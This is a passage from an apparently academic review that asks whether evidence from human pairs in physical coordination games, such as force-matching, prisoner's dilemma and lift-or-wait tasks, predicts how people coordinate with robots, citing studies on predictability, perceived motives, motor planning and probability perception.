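Predictability could help a robot. Fictitious play suits a partner who repeats the same behaviour, and a robot can do this more exactly than any person. That fits the pick-and-place pilot, where the robot that kept adapting had the most safety stops, and the studies in which people scored more with opaque robots. But a robot can also switch strategy abruptly after a software update or when its estimates change, and a person who relies on its regularity may be slow to notice.

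People may also think differently about a robot's motives. In the pendulum study, participants thought a robot that made them work harder was less likely to share their goal. People may also care less about sparing a robot effort than about sparing a person, which would make them behave more like the self-interested players in these games. If so, how much people cooperate when they knowingly play the prisoner's dilemma with each other may not be a good predictor of how they treat a robot.

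Some evidence suggests that people predict human and robot partners differently, as the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* concludes. In one experiment it describes, participants pressed a button when a ring in a picture was one colour, while a partner responded to the other colour. The results suggested that people include a human partner's actions in their own motor plans. If they do this less with a robot, they may depend more on what they can see and feel it doing.

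Individuals may also differ in how they respond to people and robots. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), 96 people each played 72 rounds against people and 36 against a robot that followed fixed rules. One participant averaged 16 points against people and 43 against the robot, while another averaged 61 and 39. Part of the difference must come from which people they faced, but someone's results with people may be a poor predictor of how they will do with a machine.

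A Bayesian equilibrium also assumes that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, which none of the force-matching experiments tests directly. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is a pilot study of how ten people perceive probabilities while moving a handle that a robot also pushes. Small distortions in how people perceive probabilities could matter. In the lift-or-wait game, a person who treats a 70% chance that the robot is ready as 60% will wait, even though lifting would be worth 0.1 on average.

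The evidence from human pairs therefore seems most useful for a robot that is in continuous contact with someone over many repetitions and changes its behaviour slowly. It is a weaker guide to first encounters, where the person must rely on beliefs about robots in general, and to tasks where the robot's apparent motives affect how hard the person is willing to work.
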